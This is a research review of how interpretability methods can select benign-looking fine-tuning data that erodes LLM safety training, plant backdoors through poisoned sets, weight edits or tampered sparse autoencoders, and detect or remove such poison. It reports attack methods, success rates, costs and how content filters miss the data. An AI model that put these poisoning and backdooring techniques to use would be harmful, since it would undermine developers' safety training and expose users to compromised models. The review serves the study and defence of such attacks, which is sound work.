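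Predictions can also fail because the relevant pattern doesn't exist yet. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model behave badly far outside programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 similar but secure code examples with the gradients of harmful responses. In models already misaligned by this training, an insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for Mistral and 60.4% for Qwen. In the original models, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, where chance is 50%. The signal can therefore help investigate a model after it has been misaligned, but it is of little use for planning an attack on a clean one.

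### Choosing harmless examples that do the most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, moved from predicting which harmless-looking data would weaken safety to selecting it. They first used keywords to remove openly malicious examples from Alpaca and Dolly. From what was left, they picked the 100 examples that most resembled a few harmful ones, judging resemblance by activations in one version and by gradients in another. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, which had complied with none of their 520 harmful requests, on the selected examples.

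After training on 100 Alpaca examples chosen by activations, the model complied with 71% of the requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Training on 100 openly harmful examples did no more damage, with 66% compliance. With Dolly examples, compliance was 32% when they were chosen by activations, 53% when chosen by gradients, and 8% when chosen at random.

Much of the gain on Alpaca did not require looking inside the model. He and colleagues noticed that many of the chosen examples were lists or maths questions, so they used keywords to find such examples and picked 100 of each kind at random. The lists led to 39% compliance and the maths questions to 56%. With the maths questions as the baseline, looking inside the model accounts for about 15 points of the 58-point gain.

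The activation method also failed on GSM8K, where it ranked the examples backwards. Training on the 100 examples it rated most dangerous led to 18% compliance, compared with 47% for the 100 it rated safest. Ranking by gradients, which reflect the effect of training more directly, gave the correct order.

*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to look for outliers, harmless examples that are unusual for the given model. The method doesn't use harmful examples for comparison. GPT-4 rated the fine-tuned model's responses to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

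| 100 examples used for fine-tuning | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Chosen by He and colleagues' gradient method | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| Outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples gave 3.55. The outliers did not clearly beat the earlier method, but an attacker would need less to find them.

Guan and colleagues concede that hardly anyone fine-tunes on only 100 examples, and that a model trained this way would do its job badly enough to raise suspicion. They therefore also mixed outliers into ordinary data. When outliers made up 1% of a dataset of about 2,000 examples, the model became noticeably more harmful than one trained on random examples alone. Adding as few as five examples of safe behaviour to the fine-tuning data reduced harmfulness.

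In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) returned to directions, building one for compliance from 100 harmful requests, each paired with a response that complied and one that refused. They scored the examples in Alpaca and Dolly much as the persona vectors method does, but replaced the model's own response with a stand-in that takes less compute. They then fine-tuned three models on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests that drew a harmful response. The content classifier is Llama Guard, a model that estimates how likely a prompt and response are to be unsafe.

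| Model and dataset | Before | 1,000 random | 1,000 by content classifier | 1,000 by direction | 10,000 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 3.5 | 18.5 | 25.0 | 51.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 3.5 | 20.0 | 84.5 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 9.5 | 14.0 | 19.5 | 32.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 9.5 | 13.0 | 38.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 6.5 | 9.0 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 51.5 |
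| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 6.5 | 10.5 | 83.5 | 88.0 | 83.5 |

The direction predicts how training examples affect safety. Examples chosen with it did 14 to 78 points more damage than random ones. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples left five of the six models at 1.5% or below, safer than before.

The direction beat random choice by 47 points on average, but it beat the classifier, which reads only the text, by just 16. In three of the six rows, its lead over the classifier was less than 5 points. Most of the advantage comes from two rows, Llama 3 with Alpaca and Llama 3.1 with Dolly.

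The last column matters to a fine-tuning customer because she can upload as much data as she likes. In five of the six rows, 10,000 random examples did more damage than the 1,000 chosen ones or came within 10 points. (The bottom figure is doubtful because the paper prints the same three benchmark scores for a different method on Llama 3.) Selection mostly lets her use fewer examples, which she doesn't need to do. It is more useful to a contributor who can supply only a small part of somebody else's dataset, but Zhang and colleagues' selection experiments don't mix the chosen examples with other data.

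Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.9 between each dataset's average score on the direction and GPT-4's ratings of how compliant its responses are. This shows that the direction measures compliance in text, but it does not measure how well the method predicts behaviour after training.

### What content filters miss

The selected examples appeal to an attacker mainly because they contain little that a content filter would detect. Guan and colleagues found that two widely used moderation tools flagged far fewer of their outliers than of the examples in a standard harmful dataset. A provider that only screens uploads for harmful text would probably accept them.

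Llama Guard's success at choosing examples complicates this. A filter removes only examples that score above some threshold, but scores below it can still help identify the riskier examples. Some of the data may also not be harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that moderation tools flag some examples in datasets that researchers treat as benign. If that explains Llama Guard's success, an ordinary filter with a stricter threshold would remove part of the danger.

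The chosen examples don't stand out by their effect on general ability either. In Guan and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on 100 outliers lowered the model's score on a general benchmark from 5.40 to 3.85 with Alpaca and 3.48 with Dolly. Random examples lowered it further, to 3.61 and 2.91. A developer who compared the outlier-trained and randomly trained models on ordinary tasks couldn't tell which was poisoned, though testing them directly with harmful requests would show it immediately.

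### Choosing with one model and attacking another

He et al. also tested how well examples chosen with a proxy model transfer to other models. They chose 100 Alpaca examples using the activations of Llama 2 7B, then fine-tuned that model and three others on them.

| Model fine-tuned | Harmful compliance, random examples | Harmful compliance, chosen examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (used for choosing) | 13.0% | 71.0% | 58 points |
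| Llama 2 13B | 28.8% | 71.8% | 43 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.9% | 57.0% | 31 points |
| Gemma 7B | 34.2% | 49.3% | 15 points |

The gain shrinks as the target becomes less like the proxy, although part of the drop comes from random examples doing more damage to the other models. Only about a quarter of the gain remained for Gemma, which comes from a different company. Examples that Guan and colleagues chose with Llama 2 7B also weakened safety in four newer models from four different families, and in Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

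Gradient scores gave mixed results across model families. When Reddy and colleagues compared the misaligned Mistral model's gradients on code with its gradients on Qwen's harmful responses, insecure examples scored higher than secure ones 83.2% of the time. With Qwen's gradients and Mistral's responses, insecure examples scored higher only 24.7% of the time, much worse than guessing. Yet scores from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters worked well enough to build a filter that made Llama and OLMo models harder to jailbreak.

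Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), who present a different method also called *DataShield*, measured how much worse filtering works when the scores come from a proxy instead of the target model. They removed the riskiest-scoring fifth of Dolly and fine-tuned four models on the rest. Models trained on all of Dolly gave harmful responses to an average of 46% of the requests in one benchmark, and removing examples at random lowered this to 39%. An older activation-based method lowered it to 17% when it used the target model's own activations and to 23% when it used other models, so the proxies kept most of the benefit. Wu and colleagues' own method, which averages scores from three models other than the target, lowered it to 11%. Averaging over more models generally helped, though a fourth made almost no difference.

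Those experiments removed risky examples, so they are only indirect evidence about an attacker who wants to use such examples. But they suggest that part of the risk comes from the data itself rather than from how one model represents it, and that an attacker with several open models might not need access to the target model.

A proxy from the target's own family may work even better. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), trait directions from early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B could still steer the finished chat model. So an attacker with an open base model might already have a usable direction for a private model built on it. But a direction that steers a model may not predict how data will change it, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether its findings about persona vectors transfer between models or hold after fine-tuning.

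### The same damage without an inside view

An attacker may not need a model's activations or gradients to weaken its safety training. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 harmless Alpaca examples without using either, and fine-tuning on them undid much of the safety training in 13 open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe responses to 94% of the harmful requests in one benchmark before fine-tuning, 88% after fine-tuning on unaltered data, and 34% after fine-tuning on the altered examples. The method also weakened three closed models from Google and OpenAI, but those attacks used the full altered dataset instead of 1,000 examples.

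Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on the HEx-PHI benchmark, as did Zhang and colleagues. In both studies, the original model gave harmful responses to about 8% of the requests. Fine-tuning on the examples that Zhang and colleagues chose by direction raised this to 22%, and fine-tuning on the examples that Guo and colleagues altered raised it to 61%. The comparison is rough, because Guo and colleagues retrained all the weights while Zhang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. Still, it gives no reason to think that using the model's activations makes this kind of attack more efficient.

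Using activations to choose training examples yields data that looks normal. Anyone reading the altered examples could notice that they were odd, whereas the chosen ones are genuine entries from a public dataset. A fine-tuning customer whose provider checks uploads only by machine may not care about the difference, but someone who publishes a dataset for others to read has more reason to care.

Output scores can also guide an attack on refusals. Wang and colleagues wrote harmless questions that a model initially tended to refuse and paired them with ordinary helpful answers. Training on these pairs also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. They used the model's probability of refusing, which requires less access than reading its activations, but they had to build a separate dataset for each model.

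In their preliminary experiments, how often a model initially refused the harmless questions in a dataset barely predicted the damage from training on it (the rank correlation across nine such datasets was 0.10). Llama 3.1 8B, for example, initially refused 91% of the questions in one dataset and 94% in another, but it answered 69% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase after training on the first and only 5% after training on the second. Wang and colleagues think that the second dataset let the model learn a narrow exception for questions of that form, while the first forced a more general change. A score that compares activations before training could miss this difference too, because it measures how far an example would move the model but not how widely the change would spread.

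## Backdoors: choosing what to plant, and tampering with the interpretability tool itself

Suppose an attacker wants an assistant that, when a request contains a certain phrase, explains how to force a neighbour's lock, and otherwise declines. She could add examples containing the phrase to a dataset and wait for a developer to train on them. She could download a finished model, change its weights and publish the result. Or she could leave the model unchanged and publish an altered sparse autoencoder (SAE), which changes the model's answers when somebody runs the two together.

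Attackers can plant a backdoor by adding examples to the training data, editing a model's weights, or publishing an altered sparse autoencoder (SAE). Only the first is data poisoning, because the other two don't change the developer's training data. Researchers call all three backdoor attacks, so a result about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

### Choosing a set of poisoned examples

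Researchers usually test a backdoor by fixing the number of poisoned examples and picking them at random, which can hide how much the choice of examples matters. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B repeatedly with the same clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples, but varied which examples they poisoned. The trigger worked on anywhere from 3% to 80% of test prompts.

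One backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests, another made it output a destructive computer command, and a third made it agree to harmful requests. Each attack used two to nine poisoned examples, chosen from a pool of 800 or 900 candidates and mixed with 100 to 1,000 clean examples. There are about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 examples from 900, too many to test by fine-tuning the model on each set.

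In their method, SAILS, they first fine-tuned the model on several hundred random training sets and recorded how well each one worked. They then trained a small language model to predict that result from a set's text. They used this predictor to score hundreds of thousands of untried sets, fine-tuned on a few of the most promising, and used the results to improve the predictor.

The table shows how often the trigger worked in the smaller version of the experiment. The influence ranking combines TRAK, a faster method related to influence functions, with a comparison of the model's activations.

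| Method | Fine-tuning runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | – | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Influence ranking | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| Influence ranking | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best random set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

SAILS beat the average random set by 53 points. The fairer comparison is with the best of the random sets an attacker could try with the same computing power, which SAILS beat by 21 points. SAILS also beat influence methods by 21 points when each had the same number of runs. The 30-point advantage in the paper's abstract comes from comparing 1,500 runs with 10.

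SAILS's predictor uses only the text of the poisoned examples and learns from the measured results. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it also works on models whose weights are private. Muhamed and colleagues used SAILS on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a fine-tuning service that doesn't show customers the weights or activations. After 200 runs, SAILS found a pair of poisoned examples that made the trigger work 72% of the time, compared with 46% for the best random pair and 16% for the average one.

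They also tried predictors that could read the target model's activations. Averaged over the three backdoors, the text-only predictor closed 82% of the gap between random choice and perfect choice, and the two with activations closed 85% and 87%. Most of the difference came from the command backdoor, where the text-only predictor closed 64% of the gap and the other two closed 85% and 79%. Access to activations may therefore help with some backdoors, but these figures come from one test with about 500 training sets.

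The influence ranking used the model's gradients and activations, but with 1,500 runs it did no better on average than trying sets at random. It is more useful to an attacker who can do only a few runs. On a model with 360 million parameters, it reached 36% after 10 runs, but random search overtook it before 100 runs.

### Why ranking single examples falls short

Influence methods score each example separately, but poisoned examples affect one another. Muhamed and colleagues write the success of a set as

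success = c + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

where zᵢ is 1 if example i is in the set and 0 if it isn't. The number aᵢ is what example i contributes by itself, and bᵢⱼ is what examples i and j gain or lose by appearing together. If two examples teach the same thing, bᵢⱼ is negative. A ranking of single examples uses only the first sum, so even perfect estimates of every aᵢ can lead to a poor set.

The refusal backdoor shows how large these interactions can be. When the researchers built a set by repeatedly adding whichever example helped most, the trigger never worked with two examples, worked 33% of the time with three, and 76% with four. The four examples that did best individually reached only 49% together, and four copies of the single best example reached 0%.

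Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small poisoned set may fail to plant a backdoor when a model trains on it alone, yet succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task in the same format. The poisoned set alone doesn't show whether the bad behaviour depends on the trigger or applies to the whole task, and the clean examples show that it depends on the trigger. A reviewer who judges examples one at a time could therefore underestimate the dataset's effect on the model.

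More clean data can also defeat an attack. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data and kept their chosen sets, success fell to 0% under their usual training procedure, which processes the whole dataset at every step. With the small random batches that developers normally use, some runs still reached 71%. Success varied a lot between runs, so a set that works in an attacker's tests may fail in the developer's training.

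The benefit carried over only partly to other models. Sets chosen for Llama 3 8B beat the best of ten random sets on six of nine other models for the refusal and compliance backdoors, and on four of nine for the command backdoor. Muhamed and colleagues did not test pretraining data, preference data or active defences.

An attacker with a similar model and similar clean data could afford this search, which Muhamed and colleagues estimate costs $75 to $150. SAILS is therefore the baseline that an interpretability tool has to beat for backdoors planted during supervised fine-tuning, and the influence methods in these tests did much worse.

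### How a model stores a planted behaviour

Interpretability has revealed more about backdoors that a model has already learned. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček et al., 2026) studied image classifiers that cut a picture into small squares and process them much as a language model processes words. Other researchers had poisoned 1% to 10% of the training images with a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern, so that the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to any picture containing the trigger.

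Karayalçin and colleagues took pairs of pictures, identical except for the trigger, and averaged the difference in activations to get a direction, r. The refusal direction in language models is found in the same way. To test whether the classifier uses r, they added it to the activations for clean pictures. On average, the classifier then gave 93.7% of those pictures the attacker's label.

They also removed the direction from the weights. If r has length 1, the new weights are

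W′ = W − r rᵀ W

which stops each layer from writing anything along r. Across 33 classifiers in which the backdoor had worked at least 90% of the time, average success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one point. The main exception was a trigger blended across the whole picture, which survived in classifiers trained on one of the three datasets. The method needs the trigger in advance, so Karayalçin and colleagues present it as a way of studying backdoors and not as a defence.

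A backdoor in a language model can reuse parts that already do something similar. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied three models, with up to 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. The trigger, three Latin words, makes the models switch from English to French or German. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one word to another. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for choosing the output language in ordinary text. Three to six heads appeared on both lists, far more than expected by chance.

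*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), however, found that in the 8-billion-parameter version the signal travels in a form separate from the model's ordinary representation of which language it is using. The two findings are compatible if the backdoor uses its own signal in the middle layers and the usual components to produce the French. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components.

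The training method also affects how much of the model a backdoor occupies. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak and Szablewski (2026) fine-tuned three small models on poisoned data with a version of LoRA that keeps only a few of its added components active at a time. The part of the model responsible for the backdoor was up to ten times smaller than with ordinary LoRA, and they could remove it without making the model worse at following instructions.

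### Corrupting a known circuit

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) reports the experiment closest to designing training data from a known mechanism. It uses GPT-2 small, an early language model, and sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", which should continue with "Rebecca". Earlier researchers had identified the circuit, the set of attention heads that produces this answer. Some heads detect that "Mark" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

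Chhabra and colleagues designed three corrupted datasets around this circuit. In one, the sentences ended with a name that hadn't appeared earlier, such as "Stephanie", to disrupt the copying heads. After three passes through this data, the model still scored the right name higher, but only slightly. In another dataset, the sentences ended with the repeated name, "Mark". At first, the model scored the right name above the repeated one by an average of 3.55, but after five passes it scored the repeated name higher by 11.06. The third dataset caused no noticeable change.

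The damage mostly affected heads in the original circuit. For example, the copying heads began to promote the repeated name. Training the damaged model on correct sentences restored the original circuit. A second circuit, which compares numbers, showed the same pattern of damage and recovery.

### Could an attacker use these findings to choose data?

Chhabra and colleagues only hypothesise that knowledge of a model's mechanisms could guide poisoning, and their experiment gives little support for this. Anyone who wanted the model to name the wrong person would write sentences that end with the wrong person, even without knowing about the copying heads. The experiment doesn't compare data designed using the circuit with data designed without it, and one of the three designs had no noticeable effect.

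A backdoor direction exists only in a model that has already learned the backdoor. An attacker could plant the backdoor in a proxy model, find the direction there, and look for training examples that push activations along it, much as persona vectors can score fine-tuning data. Nobody has tested whether those examples would plant the backdoor more efficiently in another model. In the closest test, by Muhamed and colleagues, access to activations improved the choice of examples only slightly.

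The language-switching results also suggest that a model may learn a backdoor more easily when it already has the parts to produce the behaviour. This would fit with Infusion, which mostly amplified tendencies that models already had. But Lasnier and colleagues studied finished models and didn't measure how much poisoned data each behaviour needed. Using any of these findings to choose training data is still conjecture.

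### Backdoors written into the weights

Knowledge of a model's internals has been more useful to attackers who edit weights directly than to those who poison data. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) argued that researchers had confused the goal of planting a backdoor with the method of poisoning data. They switched off individual neurons in trained image classifiers to find which ones the classifiers could do without, then changed the weights by hand. Their backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by at most about 3%. The attack needed a few sample pictures but no access to the training data.

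Research on editing facts gave attackers more detail about which parts of a language model matter for recalling them. *DualEdit* (2025) summarises the main methods. ROME, from 2022, finds a layer that matters for recalling a fact and rewrites the fact there, and MEMIT, from 2023, changes many facts at once across several layers. Both treat parts of the network as a lookup table. In "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", the model's representation of "CEO of Apple" is the key, and "Tim Cook" is the value it retrieves.

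A backdoor fits the same scheme, with the trigger as the key and the attacker's chosen output as the value. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this scheme to plant backdoors in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with 15 examples. On GPT-2 XL, the edit took two minutes, and the trigger then worked on every test sentence in a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15 examples made the trigger work 74% of the time and cut the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by a quarter, while the edit left that score almost unchanged. In most tests, the backdoor also survived later fine-tuning on clean data.

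This is a large gain in efficiency and specificity, but it isn't clear how much came from knowing where the model stores information. BadEdit chose its layers with causal tracing, which swaps activations between runs of a model to find the layers that matter for recalling a fact. Tracing pointed to layers 15 to 17 of GPT-2 XL, yet edits anywhere from layer 15 to layer 35 worked nearly every time. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that editing weights away from where tracing locates a fact can still change it. The general idea of a lookup table probably helped more than knowing the exact location.

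Later methods planted more complex behaviour. According to *DualEdit*, a 2025 method called JailbreakEdit links a trigger to compliance in general, so the model answers requests it would normally refuse. *Concept-ROT* also went beyond fixed outputs.

All of these attackers have to persuade somebody to use the altered copy, which may not be difficult. *Position*, a 2025 paper on the dangers of model editing, warns that people can upload and download altered models without any verification. A developer who checks only the training data would miss the tampering, because the attacker never poisoned that data.

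### A tampered sparse autoencoder

An attacker can also put a backdoor in an interpretability tool, such as an SAE. To steer a model with an SAE, a user often changes some features and replaces the model's original activations with x̂, the activations that the SAE's decoder rebuilds, so the SAE becomes part of the system that produces the answers. A user who only wants to read the features can ignore x̂.

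In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered the decoders of published SAEs for three language models and left the models unchanged. They chose a harmless behaviour to plant, adding a line that prints "Hello World" to any program the model writes. With the original SAEs, the models never added the line.

Loss recovered, a standard measure of SAE quality, is the share of a model's predictive ability that remains when x̂ replaces the original activations. The table shows how much it changed at three layers of each model.

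| Model | Programs with the added line (median over all layers) | Change in loss recovered, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.4% | 0.0 to +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | −0.5 to −0.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 87.8% | −16.3 to −1.1 |

For Gemma and Llama, a user who checked loss recovered would have seen nothing suspicious. At two Gemma layers, the altered SAE scored slightly better than the original. The drop was easier to see at one Qwen layer, from 77% to 60%, although the original Qwen SAEs were already poor. Two tests of how well a user can control a model through its features also gave nearly the same results before and after the attack.

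Other checks, such as counting the active features or reading the names people give them, could not have detected this attack. Ahlers and colleagues left the encoder unchanged, so the SAE computes the same features for any given activations as it did before, and these checks don't test what the decoder does with them.

Testing the programs didn't clearly expose the attack either, because inserting even an unaltered SAE can damage a model. Llama passed 67.6% of the programming tests without an SAE. Across layers, it passed a median of 20.1% with the original SAE and 33.8% with the altered one. Reading a few of the programs would have exposed the attack, since most contained an unrequested line.

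A backdoor with a trigger would be harder to notice, but Ahlers and colleagues could rarely make one work reliably. They trained SAEs to add the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and to leave it out when the year was 2023. At the best Gemma layer, the SAE behaved as intended in both years on 98.6% of tasks. The median across layers was only 9% for Gemma, 10% for Qwen and 14% for Llama. But an attacker needs only one layer where the backdoor works, because she can choose which SAE to publish.

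Ahlers and colleagues trained the decoder on examples of the behaviour they wanted, much as one would fine-tune a model. They didn't use interpretability to guide the attack and never needed to know what any feature meant. They ran each experiment once, with one planted behaviour, and did not test whether backdoor detection methods would find it.

Anyone who downloads an SAE and inserts it into a model should therefore treat it with the same caution as the model's own weights. Ahlers and colleagues recommend getting it from a trusted source, checking that the file matches the publisher's, and comparing the model's answers with and without the SAE on varied prompts. They haven't tested how well these precautions work. Someone who only reads features, without putting anything back into the model, isn't exposed to this attack.

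That includes a developer who uses an SAE to search a dataset for poison, because the search depends on the encoder. Tampering with the encoder might make the search return wrong results, but Ahlers and colleagues didn't study that.

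## Finding and removing poisoned data with the same tools

A developer can use these tools to look for poison before or after training. Before training, she has to guess what poison would look like because she has no bad behaviour to explain. Once a trained model has misbehaved, she can work backwards from the behaviour. If she downloaded a finished model and has never seen its training data, she may have only its weights to examine.

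### Screening data before training

Activation clustering, a filter from 2018, assumes that a classifier represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones with the same label. It splits the examples in each class into two groups by their activations and flags the smaller group. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500 of the 50,000 images poisoned, using three attacks. It flagged 93–99% of the poisoned images, but only about 2% of the images it flagged were poisoned, compared with the 1% expected from picking images at random. In one case, it flagged roughly 22,500 images to catch 496 poisoned ones. The developer also has to train a model on the suspect data before running the filter.

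Reddy and colleagues point out that such filters suit language models even less, because harmful text examples may share no label and form no cluster. Their own filter uses gradients. They computed how training on each of 43,469 unsafe responses from a public safety dataset would change a small Qwen model. They then did the same for every example in Tulu 3, a public SFT dataset, and removed the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of the unsafe responses.

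Computing gradients for a whole dataset usually takes too much compute. Reddy and colleagues computed them only for the last four blocks of the model and compressed each gradient to a short list of numbers. This let them process all 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight data-centre graphics cards. The filter needs the weights of an open model, but not those of the model the developer plans to train.

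They then fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on the remaining data and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. The table shows how often the attack worked. The content filter was a language model that rated each example for safety and removed the worst fifth.

| Model | All data | Content filter | Gradient filter |
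|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient filter lowered attack success by 7 to 11 percentage points, while the content filter barely changed it. The 22% reduction that Reddy and colleagues report is the relative change for Qwen. Scores on coding, maths and medical questions mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. About a third of the attacks still succeeded after filtering. The removed examples included many with Python error messages and simple arithmetic stories, but nobody has shown that these features cause the damage.

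A simpler filter measures how far an example's activations lie along a persona vector. Kowal and colleagues used the vector for "evil" on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

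This is the cruder version of the persona-vector score, and it accounts for the 20-fold speedup over influence functions that Kowal and colleagues report. It sometimes missed bad examples that didn't resemble the test questions, so it is poorly suited to finding poison designed to look unrelated to its effect.

None of this data came from an attacker. Reddy and colleagues filtered an ordinary dataset, Kowal and colleagues filtered ordinary conversations, and the cleaning runs with SAFER removed annotation mistakes. The results show that the filters can find accidental damage, but not how well they would find poison that an attacker had chosen with the same tools.

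### Choosing examples that repair refusals

A developer can also use a probe to decide which safety examples to add. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a linear probe on 256 examples to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. In models with weak safety training, the probe's score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and stayed high, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. These models seemed to detect that the request was harmful but failed to refuse it.

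The size of the drop gives each safety example a score:

score = highest refusal score during the reasoning − refusal score just before the answer

Suppose the model reasons about a request to force a neighbour's lock, and the probe's reading reaches 0.9 before falling to 0.2. The example's score is the size of that drop, 0.7. Training on the correct refusal should teach the model to do something it doesn't yet do, while the model has less to learn from an example with no drop.

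Yin and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the 700 highest-scoring examples out of 40,000. Across two benchmarks, attack success fell from 19–38% to 3–6%. Training on all 40,000 examples reduced it to 1–2.5%. The 700 examples make up 1.75% of the data, although the paper's introduction gives the share as 1.3% and attack success as below 5%.

It isn't clear how much the probe contributed, because the main comparison doesn't include a set of 700 random examples. If the models already recognise harmful requests, almost any small set of refusals might help. Training on 5,600 examples that a language model chose by judging their content gave attack success rates between 1.5% and 6.5%. Selecting examples with the probe requires access to the model's activations. It might help repair a model weakened by poisoned data, but Yin and colleagues didn't test it on one.

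### Tracing a wrong answer back to the poison

Influence functions should be able to rank the training examples that caused a model's wrong answer. In practice, *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the image study, found that leading methods such as EK-FAC and TRAK often fail to identify the poisoned examples.

Their own method starts from one test image that the poisoned model gets wrong. It computes each training image's influence on that wrong answer, then gives the test image a random label, blurs or rotates it, and computes the influence again:

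change = influence on the altered test image − influence on the original

The alteration breaks the link between the poison and the wrong answer, so a poisoned image's influence should fall sharply. For example, a poisoned image's influence might fall from 9 to 1, while a clean image's falls from 3 to 2.5. Some clean images also lose much of their influence after a single alteration, so the method repeats the test with several alterations and flags only the images whose influence drops sharply nearly every time.

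The table compares it with plain EK-FAC on three attacks. "Caught" is the share of poisoned images that the method flagged, and "correct" is the share of flagged images that were poisoned.

| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC: caught | EK-FAC: correct | Delta-Influence: caught | Delta-Influence: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
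| CIFAR-10, visible patch | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, visible patch | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |

Retraining without the images that Delta-Influence flagged brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases, compared with three for EK-FAC. Delta-Influence also flagged many clean images, but removing them reduced accuracy only slightly.

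Witches' Brew is the most relevant of the three attacks because it designs its poison with information from inside a model. It uses the model's gradients to make faint changes to training images and leaves their labels correct. On CIFAR-10, the images that EK-FAC flagged were slightly less likely to be poisoned than images picked at random. Delta-Influence caught only a fifth of the poison, but removing the images it flagged stopped the attack. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other four-fifths of the poison, the attack still worked every time, so it depended on the few poisoned images that Delta-Influence had caught.

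The method failed on the Witches' Brew attack in CIFAR-10 when Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of a wrong answer. Starting from more wrong answers helped with the other attacks. On a set of larger photographs with a visible patch, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49% with one wrong answer to 67% with ten. All of these experiments used image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

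### Tracing behaviour in language models

Another problem with tracing a single response from a language model is that influence functions tend to pick out training text that shares its wording. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on objectionable opinions and asked it about revenge. Its violent answer also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. They used an SAE to group the training examples by topic and added up each group's influence. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highly. Concept Influence, which measures each example's effect on the "evil" vector instead of on the wording, ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest.

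Concept Influence is as slow as influence functions, but it gave the best results in the tests with deliberately bad training data. To use it, a developer needs the model's weights, its training data and a direction for the behaviour, so she has to know what kind of behaviour to look for.

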